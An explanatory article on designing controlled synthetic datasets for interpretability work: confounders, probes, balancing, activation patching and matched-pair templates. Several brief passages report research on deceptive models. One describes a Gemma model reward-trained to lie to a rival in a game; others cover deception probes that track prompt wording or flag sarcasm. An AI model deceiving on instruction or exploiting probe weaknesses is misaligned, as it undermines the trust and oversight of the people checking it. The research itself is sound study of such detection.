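# Controlled synthetic datasets that isolate one behaviour for interpretability research

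## What an interpretability experiment needs from its data

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's parameters, often billions of them, so no design document explains how the network works. Researchers run it on chosen inputs, record or alter its intermediate computations, and infer the mechanism from the results. Their conclusions therefore depend on the inputs they choose. A controlled synthetic dataset is a set of texts that researchers write or generate for such an experiment so that one property changes and the properties that usually change with it cannot explain the result.

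Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the sentiment of film reviews. She collects 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, records some of the numbers the model computes as it processes each one, and trains a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether a review is positive. The classifier labels 95% of new reviews correctly. But the positive reviews are about 200 words long and the negative ones about 80, so a rule that labels every review over 130 words positive also scores 95%. The classifier may be using sentiment or length, and its accuracy is equally consistent with both.

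Sentiment is the target variable, the one property the researcher sets out to vary. Length is a confounder, a property that varies with the target variable and could explain the result instead. In a controlled dataset, the author chooses how each relevant property varies so that known confounders are unrelated to the target variable. For the film reviews, this would mean including equal numbers of positive and negative reviews among both the long and the short ones. The word-counting rule's accuracy would then drop to 50%, and a classifier that still scored 95% would have to be using something other than length. It could be using sentiment, but it could also be using another property, such as topic, unless the dataset controls for that too.

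### Inside the network

Most of this research is on transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The acting was superb. Overall, the film was", a competent model gives "great" a high probability and "terrible" a low one.

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the position of the final "was" can receive information about "superb". A feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately.

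Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running sum at a token position is the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the update in simplified form as r_next = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r), where r is the stream at one layer, and describes the stream as a shared communication channel. If an early layer adds something that marks "superb" as praise, any later layer can read it.

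The film researcher recorded activations, which are the numbers a network computes at a given layer and token position. One example is the residual stream at the final "was" after layer 10.

A direction is a vector in activation space along which researchers think the model represents a property. A simple way to find a candidate direction for sentiment is to subtract the average activation on negative reviews from the average on positive ones. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction from the residual stream was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

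The researcher's small classifier was a probe, which means it was trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation h, and its weights w define a direction in activation space. Ferrando and colleagues caution that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. So the 95% accuracy doesn't establish which property the probe detects or whether the model uses it.

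Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on a sentence containing "superb" and saves one activation, then runs it on the same sentence with "dreadful" instead, replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "terrible" towards "great", that activation carries something that affects the answer.

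The researcher can measure this movement with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for one answer minus the score for the opposite answer, here "great" minus "terrible". If the difference is +3 after "superb" and −2 after "dreadful", a patch that raises the second figure to +1 has covered three of the five units between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most because it captures partial effects and is unaffected by components that raise both scores equally, such as one that only signals that an adjective is due. They also warn that a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and look like a success.

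A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out one task. In the film example, it might contain the attention units that move information from "superb" to the final "was" and the later MLPs that use it to raise the score for "great". A circuit can be a very small part of the network. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to recover one with 68 of the about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, a heavily studied language model from 2019.

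### Equal accuracy, different measurements

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) expresses the worry about the film probe mathematically. Let T be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let N be 1 for a long review and 0 for a short one. One probe outputs T. Another outputs T + 0.5N, which gives 1.5 for long positive reviews, 1 for short positive ones, 0.5 for long negative ones and 0 for short negative ones. Both probes separate the classes perfectly, because every positive review scores higher than every negative one. But padding a short negative review until it counts as long raises the second probe's score from 0 to 0.5, halfway to that of a short positive review, and doesn't change the first probe's score. Comparing the probes' accuracy therefore can't distinguish them, even on data with no confounding; that requires changing N while holding T fixed.

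Klein did this with real text. In one setting, the target variable was a restaurant review's sentiment about the service, and the confounder was its sentiment about the food. Klein chose training reviews in which the two agreed 90% of the time. Among probes statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one, editing only the food sentiment moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 25% to 63% in Gemma-2-9B.

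The effect came mainly from the probes' training data. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in negative and positive texts (66% and 68%). When Klein resampled the reviews so that first-person wording went with negative sentiment, the probes learned that association. Training on data in which the two were unrelated removed most of the systematic effect, though on the restaurant reviews a shift of up to 28% remained for one model. The pattern matches what the arithmetic predicts, but the study covers only linear probes on two mid-sized models, and language models did most of the vetting of the edits.

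### Behaviour, dataset, metric

Patching studies can go wrong before anyone patches an activation. Conmy and colleagues reviewed earlier circuit studies and found a common workflow. Researchers first observe a behaviour, build a dataset that reproduces it, and choose a metric for how well the model performs it. They then decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into whole layers or single neurons. Finally, they run a long series of patching experiments to remove the components and connections the behaviour does not need. They repeat the cycle with slightly different data or finer divisions until they are satisfied with the explanation.

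In one of the studies they describe, the opening step fixed the behaviour, prompts, metric and comparison set, all of which concern one narrow ability. GPT-2 Small was given prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which it continues with a number above 17. The metric was the probability of the permitted endings minus the probability of the forbidden ones. The comparison prompts used years ending in 01, so they favoured no particular ending.

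Conmy and colleagues advise this narrowness because a vague behaviour corresponds to a mix of circuits. "Understands sentiment", for example, covers recognising "superb" as praise, reversing that judgement in "not superb", and seeing that "two hours I will never get back" is a complaint. A model may handle these with different components. Researchers usually average patching effects over the whole dataset, so the result would include every component that matters for any of the three, with weights that depend on how many sentences of each type the dataset contains. A dataset with different proportions would therefore give a different "sentiment circuit" for the same model.

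The comparison inputs narrow the task as well. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, uses the much-studied sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which calls for "Mary". If the comparison sentence replaces a name with a random one, the experiment traces how the model ranks the right name above a random name, not how it produces the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where it processes the language.

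In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) object that people define narrow tasks by human concepts, while a network may divide its computation differently. They cite evidence that examples vary so much, even within one task, that a circuit can approximate the model's average performance well but its performance on individual examples badly. They suggest that it might be better to learn the division into tasks than to impose it. Even if this works, a researcher who wants to study sentiment still has to define what counts as sentiment.

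### Test inputs and training data

In the work just described, "dataset" means a collection of prompts used to test a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. Conmy and colleagues state that they train no model on theirs. A confounder in the prompts leads the researcher to misdescribe a mechanism that exists independently of them.

Controlled data can also be used to train a model, in which case it determines what the model learns. If every long review in the training set is positive and every short one is negative, the model may learn to count words. A researcher who reports that it uses length would be correct, but the model would be unsuitable for studying sentiment. Controlling the training data also allows experiments that are impossible with prompts alone, because the researcher can change one feature of the data and retrain the model. With very small models, researchers can even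 explain the model's behaviour on every input in its training distribution, which Conmy and colleagues considered intractable for language models.

A probing dataset is both test input for the language model, whose parameters stay fixed, and training data for the probe. Klein's probes could therefore learn from their training reviews a link between first-person wording and sentiment that ordinary reviews do not contain.

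Ordinary text collections rarely suit either use. As test data, they contain confounders. In Klein's Amazon reviews, words such as "not" and "never" occur in 64% of the negative texts and 30% of the positive ones. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) fitted a word-counting sentiment classifier to real film reviews and found that some words with large weights had only a spurious link to the label. The paper counts a link as genuine if one would expect the word to help determine the label, all else being equal. *Competency Problems* (2021) sets a stricter standard, under which even "amazing" should give no information about the label by itself, since the context may contain negation or sarcasm. A dataset of plain praise and plain complaint is a fair test of sentiment under the looser standard, but under the stricter one it tests vocabulary. Collecting more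 text does not help, because human writers' habits produce regularities in it, and according to *Competency Problems*, realistic datasets depart further from the stricter standard as they grow.

A researcher can select from natural text, as Klein did by resampling reviews. This works for a confounder that she has thought of and labelled, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Sentiment and one confounder with two values each make four combinations, while sentiment and ten such confounders make 2,048, some of which will hardly occur. Patching also needs a second review that matches the first in everything except its verdict, and somebody has to write that review because selection doesn't supply it.

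Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated some 380,000 sentences from a grammar, labelled each for sentiment, subject domain, voice and tense, and controlled the correlation between chosen properties. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a few active features from a large set. Autoencoders trained on large natural corpora recovered the four properties about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences. Probe performance held steady until the correlation between two properties passed 0.5, so mild confounding may do little harm, at least by this measure. Klein's result is compatible with this, because 90% agreement amounts to a correlation of 0.8. Measuring how well the natural-text autoencoders did still required labelled, generated sentences.

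In experiments on training, the source of the data is hard to control. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) notes that researchers using natural text can measure when a model learns each token, but can hardly change the underlying distribution of difficulty while holding the rest of training fixed. Its synthetic task changes only that distribution. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies how bad behaviour spreads from narrow fine-tuning to other tasks. Its models are trained from scratch on synthetic data, so the researchers can also vary the composition of the pretraining data, which would be computationally infeasible with existing large models.

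### The model has to be able to do the task

Even perfectly controlled test data is not useful if the model cannot perform the behaviour. If a model gives "great" and "terrible" nearly equal scores after both "superb" and "dreadful", the logit difference is close to zero in both runs, so patching has no difference between them to recover. A probe may not reveal this problem, because the activations can contain plenty of information about the word "superb" even when the model does not use it.

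In the *MIB* benchmark, Mueller and colleagues accordingly ask that a model generally perform well on both the task and the comparison inputs. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the "Mary and John" sentences right, 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and none of the addition problems. That model has a mechanism for names to find, but there is little point in looking for one for addition. Size is an unreliable guide to performance. Llama-3.1 8B gets 71% of the name sentences right, while Qwen-2.5 0.5B, with a sixteenth of the parameters, gets 99%. So the film researcher has to test her own model on her own sentences, both the "superb" and the "dreadful" versions, before she patches anything.

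## Which variables to hold fixed, and how

Balancing the film reviews for length rules out only one alternative explanation of the probe's 95% accuracy. Before the researcher can attribute the score to sentiment, she needs to list the other properties that could produce it and decide what to do about each. Eleven are common enough to check every time. The sentiment examples below are invented. Where someone has measured a similar effect on real data, the measurement follows the example.

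### Eleven properties that can pass for sentiment

Length should be counted in tokens, because a network's positions are tokens. Suppose the positive items are short, like "The film was great", and the negative ones longer, like "The film was a complete waste of an evening". The activation at the last token usually carries some information about how many tokens precede it, so a probe there could separate the classes by length in the earliest layers. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model recognises sentiment that early. Length does not confound every dataset, however. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to tell unsafe from safe requests in the XSTest prompt set, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt ranks above a randomly chosen safe one. Prompt length alone gave 0.508,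 close to chance, while single words gave 0.679 and the probes 0.878 to 0.931.

The position of the decisive word can mislead researchers even when sentences are the same length. "Superb" is the first word of "Superb acting carries this film", but "dreadful" is the fourth word of "This film has dreadful acting". If the whole dataset follows that pattern, patching will show that praise matters at the first position and criticism at a later one, and the researcher may conclude that the model handles the two with different components. *ACCORD* (2024), a commonsense reasoning benchmark, randomises the order of its statements so that recency bias, a preference for whatever came last, cannot correlate with the answer.

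If a word list contrasts "good", "nice" and "great" with "abysmal", "insipid" and "woeful", its positive words are also more common than its negative ones. The difference between the class averages would partly reflect word frequency. Used as a sentiment direction, it might classify "bad" as positive and "resplendent" as negative, and a test set would reveal this error only if it included words like these.

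Tokenizers also tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones. If "great" is one token and "lacklustre" is three, every word after the adjective sits two positions later in the negative sentence, so patching position by position copies one word's activation onto a different word. The model also has to combine the pieces of a split word before it can compute the word's sentiment, and a researcher who overlooks the split may report that negative sentiment takes more layers to compute than positive sentiment. Tokenizers differ in how they split words, so she has to check the word list against the tokenizer of each model she studies.

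Negative prefixes are easy to miss because the words containing them look like ordinary vocabulary. English forms many unfavourable adjectives with "un-" or "dis-", as in "unpleasant", "uninspired" and "dishonest". If the negative list contains many of these words, a component that detects "un" at the start of a word will look like a detector of negative sentiment. Adding "unforgettable" to the positive list and "dreadful" to the negative one weakens the link between prefix and sentiment.

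*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy set of restaurant remarks about pizza and sushi to show how topic can be confounded with sentiment. Praise of pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while complaints about pizza and praise of sushi each have (1 − α)/4. At α = 0, food and sentiment are unrelated. At α = 0.8, 90% of the pizza remarks are positive and 90% of the sushi remarks are negative, so a sentiment probe that detects only which food is mentioned is 90% accurate, and its direction would look like one that represents sentiment.

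In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well language learners write, using essays from nine collections in seven languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ratings, the probes averaged 0.587 on new essays from the same collections and 0.379 on collections left out of training. Their advantage over a classifier given only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.141 to 0.043. A new collection could differ in language, topic, task and rating method all at once, so how much of the drop came from topic alone is unknown.

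Sentence frames can also mislead a probe. If praise takes the form "I loved the ending" and complaint the form "The ending was a let-down", a probe can tell them apart by whether the sentence is in the first person, much like the association Klein planted in the Amazon reviews. The frame includes any text around the item. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes performed, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. The paper infers that such probes detect an intent to deceive, which comes from the instructions rather than the subject matter. But probes that had learned only the wording of the instructions could produce similar figures.

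Punctuation matters most when the probe reads the last token, because that token is often a punctuation mark. If praise ends in "!" and complaint in a full stop, the researcher may conclude that the model summarises sentiment at the end of the sentence when the probe is only detecting punctuation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found a similar problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

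If every prompt ends "Is this review (A) positive or (B) negative?", the correct letter is always A for positive reviews and B for negative ones. The same problem arises if "yes" always means positive. A sentiment probe at the last token may then detect the answer the model is about to give instead of the sentiment, and patching may locate the components that select the answer letter.

The classes can also differ in how probable their text is under the model. If someone writes praise in stock phrases and complaints in unusual ones, the praise will be more predictable. The "sentiment" direction may then represent predictability instead. The researcher can check by computing each item's average log-probability per token under the model and comparing the classes.

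Finally, the author of the text can be a confounder that introduces most of the others. If one person writes the praise and another the complaints, the probe may learn to recognise the writer. Changing the writers can show how much a probe depended on them. When *Linear Probes Transfer* moved to OR-Bench, whose prompts came from different authors using a different recipe, its probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and their lead over a text-only baseline shrank, to 0.03 for one model. *Competency Problems* discusses using many writers as a remedy. Individual habits then tend to cancel out, but habits that all the writers share, perhaps from reading the same instructions, do not.

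### Constant, matched, randomised or crossed

The simplest way to control a variable is to keep it constant. If every review has twelve tokens, length cannot explain any difference between the positive and negative ones. But the finding may then hold only for twelve-token reviews. One of the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) learned to tell true from false on factual statements without the markers that surround messages in a chat, and it can perform poorly when the input is a chat.

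Holding one variable fixed can also make two others coincide. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. If the listener is always an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on these trials to detect the true bit might therefore be detecting the prescribed answer, and more ally trials would not show which one it detects.

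Rival trials separate the two. Jayabahu used reward training to produce a version of Gemma-2-9B that always deceived the rival. On its rival trials, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A researcher could easily take this as a sign that the model had hidden or lost the truth, but the truth was still recoverable, since a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, as Jayabahu notes, so the gain may not come entirely from the mixing. The same problem arises in a sentiment dataset if every prompt asks "Is the review positive?", because "positive" and "yes" are then the same label. Asking "Is the review negative?" in half of the prompts separates the labels.

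Matching lets a variable vary but gives it the same distribution in both classes. For each positive review of 14 tokens, the researcher includes a negative one of 14 tokens. Length alone then does not predict the label in this set, and she can check her result at several lengths. The whole distribution has to match, not just the average. If the positive reviews have either 10 or 30 tokens and the negative ones all have 20, both classes can average 20, yet a rule with two length cut-offs separates them completely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which a later section covers, matched lengths by histogram. Matching on one variable can also unbalance another, such as topic if the only long negative reviews available are about restaurants.

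Randomisation sets the variable by chance, independently of the label. It suits variables with many values, such as names, film titles and option letters. Jayabahu redrew the pair of answer letters and their meanings on every trial, so each letter carried almost no information about the prescribed answer.

Randomisation balances variables on average, but a small dataset can still come out uneven. Suppose a coin flip determines whether each review mentions the director. With 20 reviews per class, the proportions in the two classes will typically differ by about 16 percentage points, since √(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16. With 200 per class, the typical difference is 5 points. After drawing the dataset, the researcher should count how often each important variable occurs in each class, and draw again or correct the set by hand if the counts are uneven.

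Randomising a cue at test time can also show whether a trained model depends on it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to small photographs, in a location that depended on the label. They tested their models with the box in place, without it, with it in a random location, and with the photograph itself swapped at random. A model trained with the boxes lost much of its accuracy when their locations were randomised, while a model trained without them was unaffected. To run the same test on text, one could end each review with a random punctuation mark.

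A crossed design contains every combination of the target variable and the chosen confounders, in equal numbers. For example, crossing two sentiments, two lengths, two topics (films and restaurants) and two answer formats (a word or an option letter) gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells, and 25 items per cell make 400 items. Each sentiment has 200 items, of which 100 are long, 100 are about films and 100 are answered with a letter. No confounder or combination of confounders predicts the sentiment.

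Crossing also lets the researcher check whether the result holds across conditions, either by training a probe on the 200 film items and testing it on the 200 restaurant items, or by looking at accuracy in each cell. Accuracy in a single cell is imprecise because the cells are small. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points on 400 test items and 6 points on 25, so a cell's score of 80% may be low only by chance.

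In the letter format, A also has to mean positive in half of the items in each letter cell. If A always means positive, the letter still coincides with the sentiment in half of the data. Cells of 24 or 26 items would be better than cells of 25, which can't be split evenly.

Each two-valued variable the researcher crosses doubles the size of the dataset, so she would cross only the two or three confounders most likely to produce her result. She would randomise names and titles, and hold constant whatever she is willing to leave out of her conclusion.

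If the texts already exist, a researcher can resample them. *Mechanism Learning* (Mao and Little, 2024) does this for unrecorded confounders, provided the data include a variable through which the cause acts on the observed features. One of its tests shows that a missed confounder is hard to notice when the held-out items come from the same confounded set. On synthetic data with two classes, a classifier trained on the confounded set and one trained on the resampled set both had an accuracy of 0.85 on confounded test data. On test data without the confounder, the first scored 0.78 and the second 0.83.

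### Searching for give-away words

Nobody can list every word that might go with one class, but a simple statistic can search for them. *Competency Problems* asks, for each word, whether the share of one label among the texts that contain it is further from one half than chance would explain. For two classes of equal size,

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of texts that contain the word and p is the share of them that are positive. If 100 texts contain "honestly" and 65 of them are positive, z = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. When a class makes up some other share p₀ of the data, p₀ replaces 0.5 and p₀(1 − p₀) replaces 0.25.

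For a single word chosen in advance, z = 3 is strong evidence, because chance produces a value that high about once in 740 cases. But in a scan of 28,000 words, the vocabulary size of the dataset *Competency Problems* examined, about 38 would reach 3 by chance. The paper therefore divides its 1% significance level by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 5. For a synthetic set with 300 words, the threshold would be about 4, so "honestly" would not reach it either, though the author might still want to look at it.

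The threshold depends on how common the word is. For a word to reach z = 5, 75% of the texts containing it must be labelled positive if there are 100 of them, but only 52.5% if there are 10,000. In SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to". *Competency Problems* then gave trained models single words as input. The predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for its 50 highest-scoring words than for its 50 lowest-scoring ones. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the gap was 2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect inside sentences may differ.

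The test assumes that texts are independent, but 100 items filled into the same five templates are not, so in a synthetic set z is better used to decide which words to inspect than to prove anything. A low z also doesn't show that a rare word is harmless. A word that occurs in 20 texts, 14 of them positive, has z = 1.8, and many such words together can let a classifier predict the label. A text-only baseline detects this combined effect.

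Rewriting each text to reverse its label does not by itself remove words that give the label away. *Competency Problems* compared film reviews with edited versions that all reversed the verdict, and found no visible improvement in the word statistics. If "amazing" becomes "awful" whenever the label changes, each word still appears with the same label as before. In a set of yes/no questions where edits changed the answer slightly less than half of the time, almost every word's association with the answer was within the range that chance would explain.

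### Whether a dataset can be fully balanced

A natural response to the test is to keep correcting the dataset until no word predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this cannot succeed. In their example, the training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word is informative. A model can still memorise the pairs. It will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and it will have no basis for labelling "good" alone.

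Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing pairs of words as well would remove the rule. In these phrases the sentiment depends on the pair, so if "very good" were positive half of the time and negative the other half, the pair would no longer predict the label. The same applies to longer combinations, and a set balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text contains nothing to learn. They leave open whether balancing up to some intermediate length would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the signal.

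They also doubt that anyone should want such a set. Readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model cannot learn this default from data in which happy and unhappy recipients are equally common. They would rather give models richer contexts, including negation and sarcasm, let models abstain when a text is ambiguous, and train them on fewer labelled examples.

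Eisenstein reaches a similar view of the practical prospects by a different argument. In his toy grammar, full balance requires food and sentiment to be unrelated and negation to occur in exactly half of the positive and half of the negative remarks. The four phrases above meet the second condition, but real reviews don't. Each addition to the grammar brings further conditions, so full balance becomes "vanishingly rare". He offers dataset authors a more useful rule than a general prohibition, which is that a correlation is worth removing if changing the word would leave the correct label the same. Swapping pizza for a film doesn't change the verdict, but swapping "delicious" for "greasy" does. Someone who knows the task has to make that distinction, because no statistic captures it.

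Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They argue against aiming to remove all of them, which an interpretability dataset rarely needs to do. It needs to rule out the alternative explanations for a particular result, in a vocabulary the author controls. Current practice in natural language inference is also selective. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks word pairs by how strongly they are associated with the contradiction label, and each of its top 15 pairs occurred with that label more than 85% of the time.

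The loss of knowledge is a problem only when the data is used for training, because a finished model keeps its defaults whatever the prompts. A probe fitted to balanced data can fail to detect those defaults, and a small model trained from scratch on the four phrases would never learn that "good" usually means praise. That may be acceptable in a study of how models handle negation, but not in a study of how they come to associate words with sentiment, because the training data would no longer contain that association.

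### Companions that belong to the behaviour

The last example is over-control, which means fixing a property that is part of the behaviour or an effect of it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two quantities that help to recognise properties that are part of the behaviour. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in texts that have both the feature and the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in texts that have neither.

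A director's name scores near zero on both necessity and sufficiency, since replacing "Spielberg" leaves a verdict unchanged. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because deleting it from "not good" reverses the sentiment, but its presence alone doesn't determine the sentiment. A researcher can safely hold the director's name fixed, but if she removes "not" from the dataset, she studies only sentiment without negation rather than sentiment as people express it.

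Joshi and colleagues tested the difference on sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. The irrelevant feature was a "!!" added to some examples, and the necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences. For each feature, they balanced the labels among examples with it and among examples without it, then trained a model on each group and tested it on the other. The change of group made little difference for "!!". For overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. Erasing overlap from the model's internal representation also cut its accuracy sharply on the hardest examples, while erasing "!!" did not.

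Finding a feature in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it as a shortcut. Overlap was as easy to read from the activations after training on balanced data as before. Likewise, a probe that finds "not" in a sentiment model isn't evidence of a shortcut, because any model that interprets "not good" correctly has to represent the "not".

Holding fixed a variable that the target variable affects can distort the dataset. Angry reviewers use more capitals and exclamation marks, so a researcher who matches natural positive and negative reviews on both will discard the angriest ones, leaving a negative class of mildly disappointed reviews. Matching on the model's output is worse. If she worries that her direction only tracks the model's tendency to answer "great", and so keeps positive and negative reviews with equal logit differences, she selects reviews on which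 sentiment made no difference to the answer. Any mechanism that uses sentiment will then seem to be missing.

When a feature always accompanies the target behaviour, it is better to keep that feature in every example and vary the target. "Not bad" and "not good" both contain a negation, so the presence of negation cannot distinguish them. *Position* (2026) applies this idea to deception probes. False statements are part of lying, so the paper kept the false statements and removed the intent to deceive, using prompts that asked for sarcasm, "wrong answers only", or the beliefs of a medieval peasant. The probes still often flagged the responses as deceptive.

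*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. Invariance tests change something that should not affect the label, such as the director's name, and sensitivity tests make the smallest change that should reverse it. Keeping "not" and replacing "good" with "bad" is a sensitivity test. Holding one feature fixed while the label changes requires changing some other part of the text, which the model may handle badly. Joshi and colleagues measured this effect. On pairs with high overlap that were not entailments, one model scored 56.2% on a purpose-built test set and 93.6% on similar pairs from its ordinary evaluation data. The purpose-built pairs relied on constructions, such as passives, that were rare in its training data.

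## Matched pairs and templates for intervention experiments

Activation patching copies an activation from one text to the corresponding place in another, so it needs matched pairs of inputs, which differ in the target variable and as little else as possible. Ideally, both inputs also have the same number of tokens, with the same roles at the same positions. A researcher can train a probe on unrelated positive and negative reviews, but can't patch between them because they have no corresponding places.

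Alignment matters because researchers identify an activation by its layer and token position. An extra word, like the three-token adjective described earlier, shifts the later tokens, so patching copies one word's activation onto a different word. If the prediction changes, the researcher can't tell whether the mismatch or the property she meant to vary caused it.

The problem returns when she averages over many pairs, because an average effect at position 2 is only informative if position 2 has the same role in every pair. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, aligns token counts for a similar reason. Its fast approximations to patching subtract one input's activations from the other's at each position, which is impossible if one input is longer.

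### Building a pair

The earlier sentence about Mary and John comes from a dataset that illustrates each step. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It calls the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

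The first step is to write a frame, such as "When [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", which fixes the grammar and the position of every slot. The second step is to list fillers for each slot. Short lists can produce many sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used the frame "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]" with 77 occupations and five verbs, which allows 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences. They chose a fixed structure so they could be reasonably confident which concepts each sentence contains.

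The researcher then runs every filler through the tokenizer of the model she is studying and discards any that takes more than one token. She has to check each word as it will appear in the text. GPT-2's tokenizer includes the preceding space in a word's token, so "John" at the start of a text is a different token from "John" later. The frames in the Wang dataset avoid this problem because they all begin with another word. The answer should also be a single token, since the logit difference compares the scores of two tokens.

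The second sentence should call for the opposite answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right completion is "John". The two sentences differ in one token.

Finally, the researcher runs the model on both sentences and keeps the pair only if the model gets both right. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Such figures depend on the sentences and the scoring rule. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. Dropping the pairs that the model fails limits the conclusion to sentences it gets right.

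*CircuitKIT* automates these checks. Before searching for a circuit, it tests whether the token counts match, whether the answer is a single token, whether the model answers correctly often enough, and whether the logit difference is large enough. It also checks for repeated pairs and unbalanced classes.

### Scoring a patch

With a pair ready, the researcher runs the model three times. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the corrupted run uses the second one. The patched run uses the second sentence again, with one activation copied from the clean run. Each time she measures the same logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It is normally negative in the corrupted run, where "John" is the right answer. The normalised patching effect is

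effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit differences are 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. The copied activation has restored three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means it restored none of the gap, and 1 means it restored all of it. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1, since a patch can push the model further towards the corrupted answer or past the clean result.

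Normalising makes pairs comparable, but it inflates the effect for pairs whose prompts the model barely distinguishes. Suppose a second pair has logit differences of 0.2, 0 and 0.6. Its effect is 3, so the average over the two pairs is about 1.9, although the second pair hardly shows the behaviour. Summing the numerators and denominators before dividing gives 5.1 / 6.2 = 0.82, which is more representative.

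The researcher can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the results can differ. Suppose component C works only if components A and B both work. Copying a clean activation into A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, so patching with clean activations finds only C. Copying a corrupted activation into A alone breaks the behaviour, so patching with corrupted activations finds all three. If C needs only one of A and B, patching with clean activations finds all three and patching with corrupted ones finds only C.

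### What the indirect object sentences rule out

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them with 100 English first names and words from a hand-made list of 20 common places and objects. Each name and word is a single token. One template is "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where the final [A] is the answer.

In all 15 frames as written, the answer is the second name mentioned. A model could get every sentence right by repeating that name, without representing who gave something to whom. The researchers therefore also used versions that swap the opening names, so the sentence begins "After [A] and [B]" but [B] is still the giver. Across both versions, the order of the names does not predict the answer.

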